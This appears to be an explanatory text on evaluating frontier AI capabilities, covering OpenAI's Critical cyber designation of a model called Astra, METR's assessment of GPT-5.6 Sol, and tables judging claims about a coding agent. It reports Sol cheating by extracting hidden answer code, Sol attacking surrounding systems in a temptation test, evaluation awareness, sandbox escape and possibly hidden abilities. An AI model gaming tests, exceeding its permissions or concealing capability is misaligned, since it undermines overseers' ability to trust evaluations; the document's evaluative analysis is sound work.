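On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown faults of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI was still testing Astra, but it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

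Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is true of every model, because no failed test reduces the probability to zero. The phrase is useful only if it means the probability is above some limit, and OpenAI didn't give one. Its response was still reasonable even if the probability was modest, because pausing some work for a few weeks does far less harm than losing control of a model with these abilities.

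By 1 September, OpenAI had direct evidence of Astra's capabilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known faults into working attacks. Astra might have seen those faults in training, so OpenAI wrote a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra discovered and used two faults that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI designated the model Critical. This still required extrapolation, since a browser and an operating system are not quite "many" systems, but OpenAI was extrapolating from Astra's successes instead of its failures.

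OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, so the case for release can't have been an inability argument. It depended on safeguards and on how the model tends to behave. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. The rule of three also applies to this zero. If OpenAI had run 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be 3%. Evaluation awareness is also a greater concern here, because a model that recognises the temptation as a test can pass by not acting on it.

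### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, although METR's main measurement had failed. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

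| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. How to score cheating depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. A buyer should count it as failure, because a repair that passes the tests without fixing the problem is useless. A security reviewer can't dismiss it so easily, since getting at hidden code may itself be a dangerous skill. If the level of concern were 16 hours, as in the earlier example, the scoring rule would determine whether the model was above or below it.

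METR instead based its conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The time-horizon test hardly changed METR's belief, so the conclusion was mostly what METR would have expected beforehand, adjusted for the scores OpenAI shared. This reasoning is legitimate, and the conclusion was probably right, because fully automating AI research takes much more than completing long software tasks. But one purpose of testing a new model is to detect a departure from the trend, and this test couldn't have shown clearly whether there was one.

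METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post because the post drew on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A model can also fall well short of full automation and still speed up research considerably. In November, METR estimated that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to dispute Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research. The estimate was for a later internal model, so it is only indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

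### What the company can now claim

The engineering team's evidence supports a narrow claim about the agent and contradicts a broad one.

| A buyer's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With one attempt, 2 million tokens and no help, the agent will repair fewer than one in ten faults like these | Supported, while the model and harness stay the same | It repaired 0 of 35, which puts the upper bound at 8% |
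| It isn't worth using when an engineer names the right file | Weakly supported | It repaired 4 of 35, and the team would lose about 13 hours a week unless automatic tests rejected most of the bad repairs |
| It can't repair faults in large codebases | False | It repaired 6 of 35 with 20 million tokens |
| It isn't worth paying for a larger token budget | Open | The score was still rising at 20 million tokens, and nobody has compared the cost with an engineer's wages |
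| AI agents can't do this work | Unsupported | The company tested only one |

If the team initially saw a 50% chance that the agent could repair a tenth of such faults at 2 million tokens, it should now put that chance at about 2%. This is far below the team's 50% threshold, so it should not buy the agent on those terms. A trial with a larger budget is worth running if it costs less than the savings the team might otherwise miss.

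The security team has more evidence than it started with, but less reassurance.

| A security reviewer's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exploit software faults | False | It succeeded on 2 of 40 exploit tasks |
| It is safe because it refuses | Unsupported | It refused 24 of the 40 tasks, which shows a propensity that an attacker may be able to get around |
| It succeeds on at most 8% of attempts to find and exploit a fault | Supported for attackers with no more help, tools or tokens than the testers had | It failed all 35 attempts |
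| No attacker will get more than one working exploit a week | Unsupported | At 200 attempts a week, an 8% success rate would give 16 |
| It isn't hiding any ability | Not established to within 1% | Fine-tuning left a 2% belief for the repair tasks, based partly on a guess, and the exploit tasks need their own check |
| The result will hold until March 2027 | Unsupported | The next test should start by 27 January |

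More failures could tighten the 8% bound, but they couldn't show that the agent is unable to exploit faults, because it has already done so twice. The security team should therefore treat the agent as capable. It could limit exploit work to customers it has vetted, watch for accounts that make hundreds of attempts, and be ready to withdraw access quickly if someone finds a better way to use the model.
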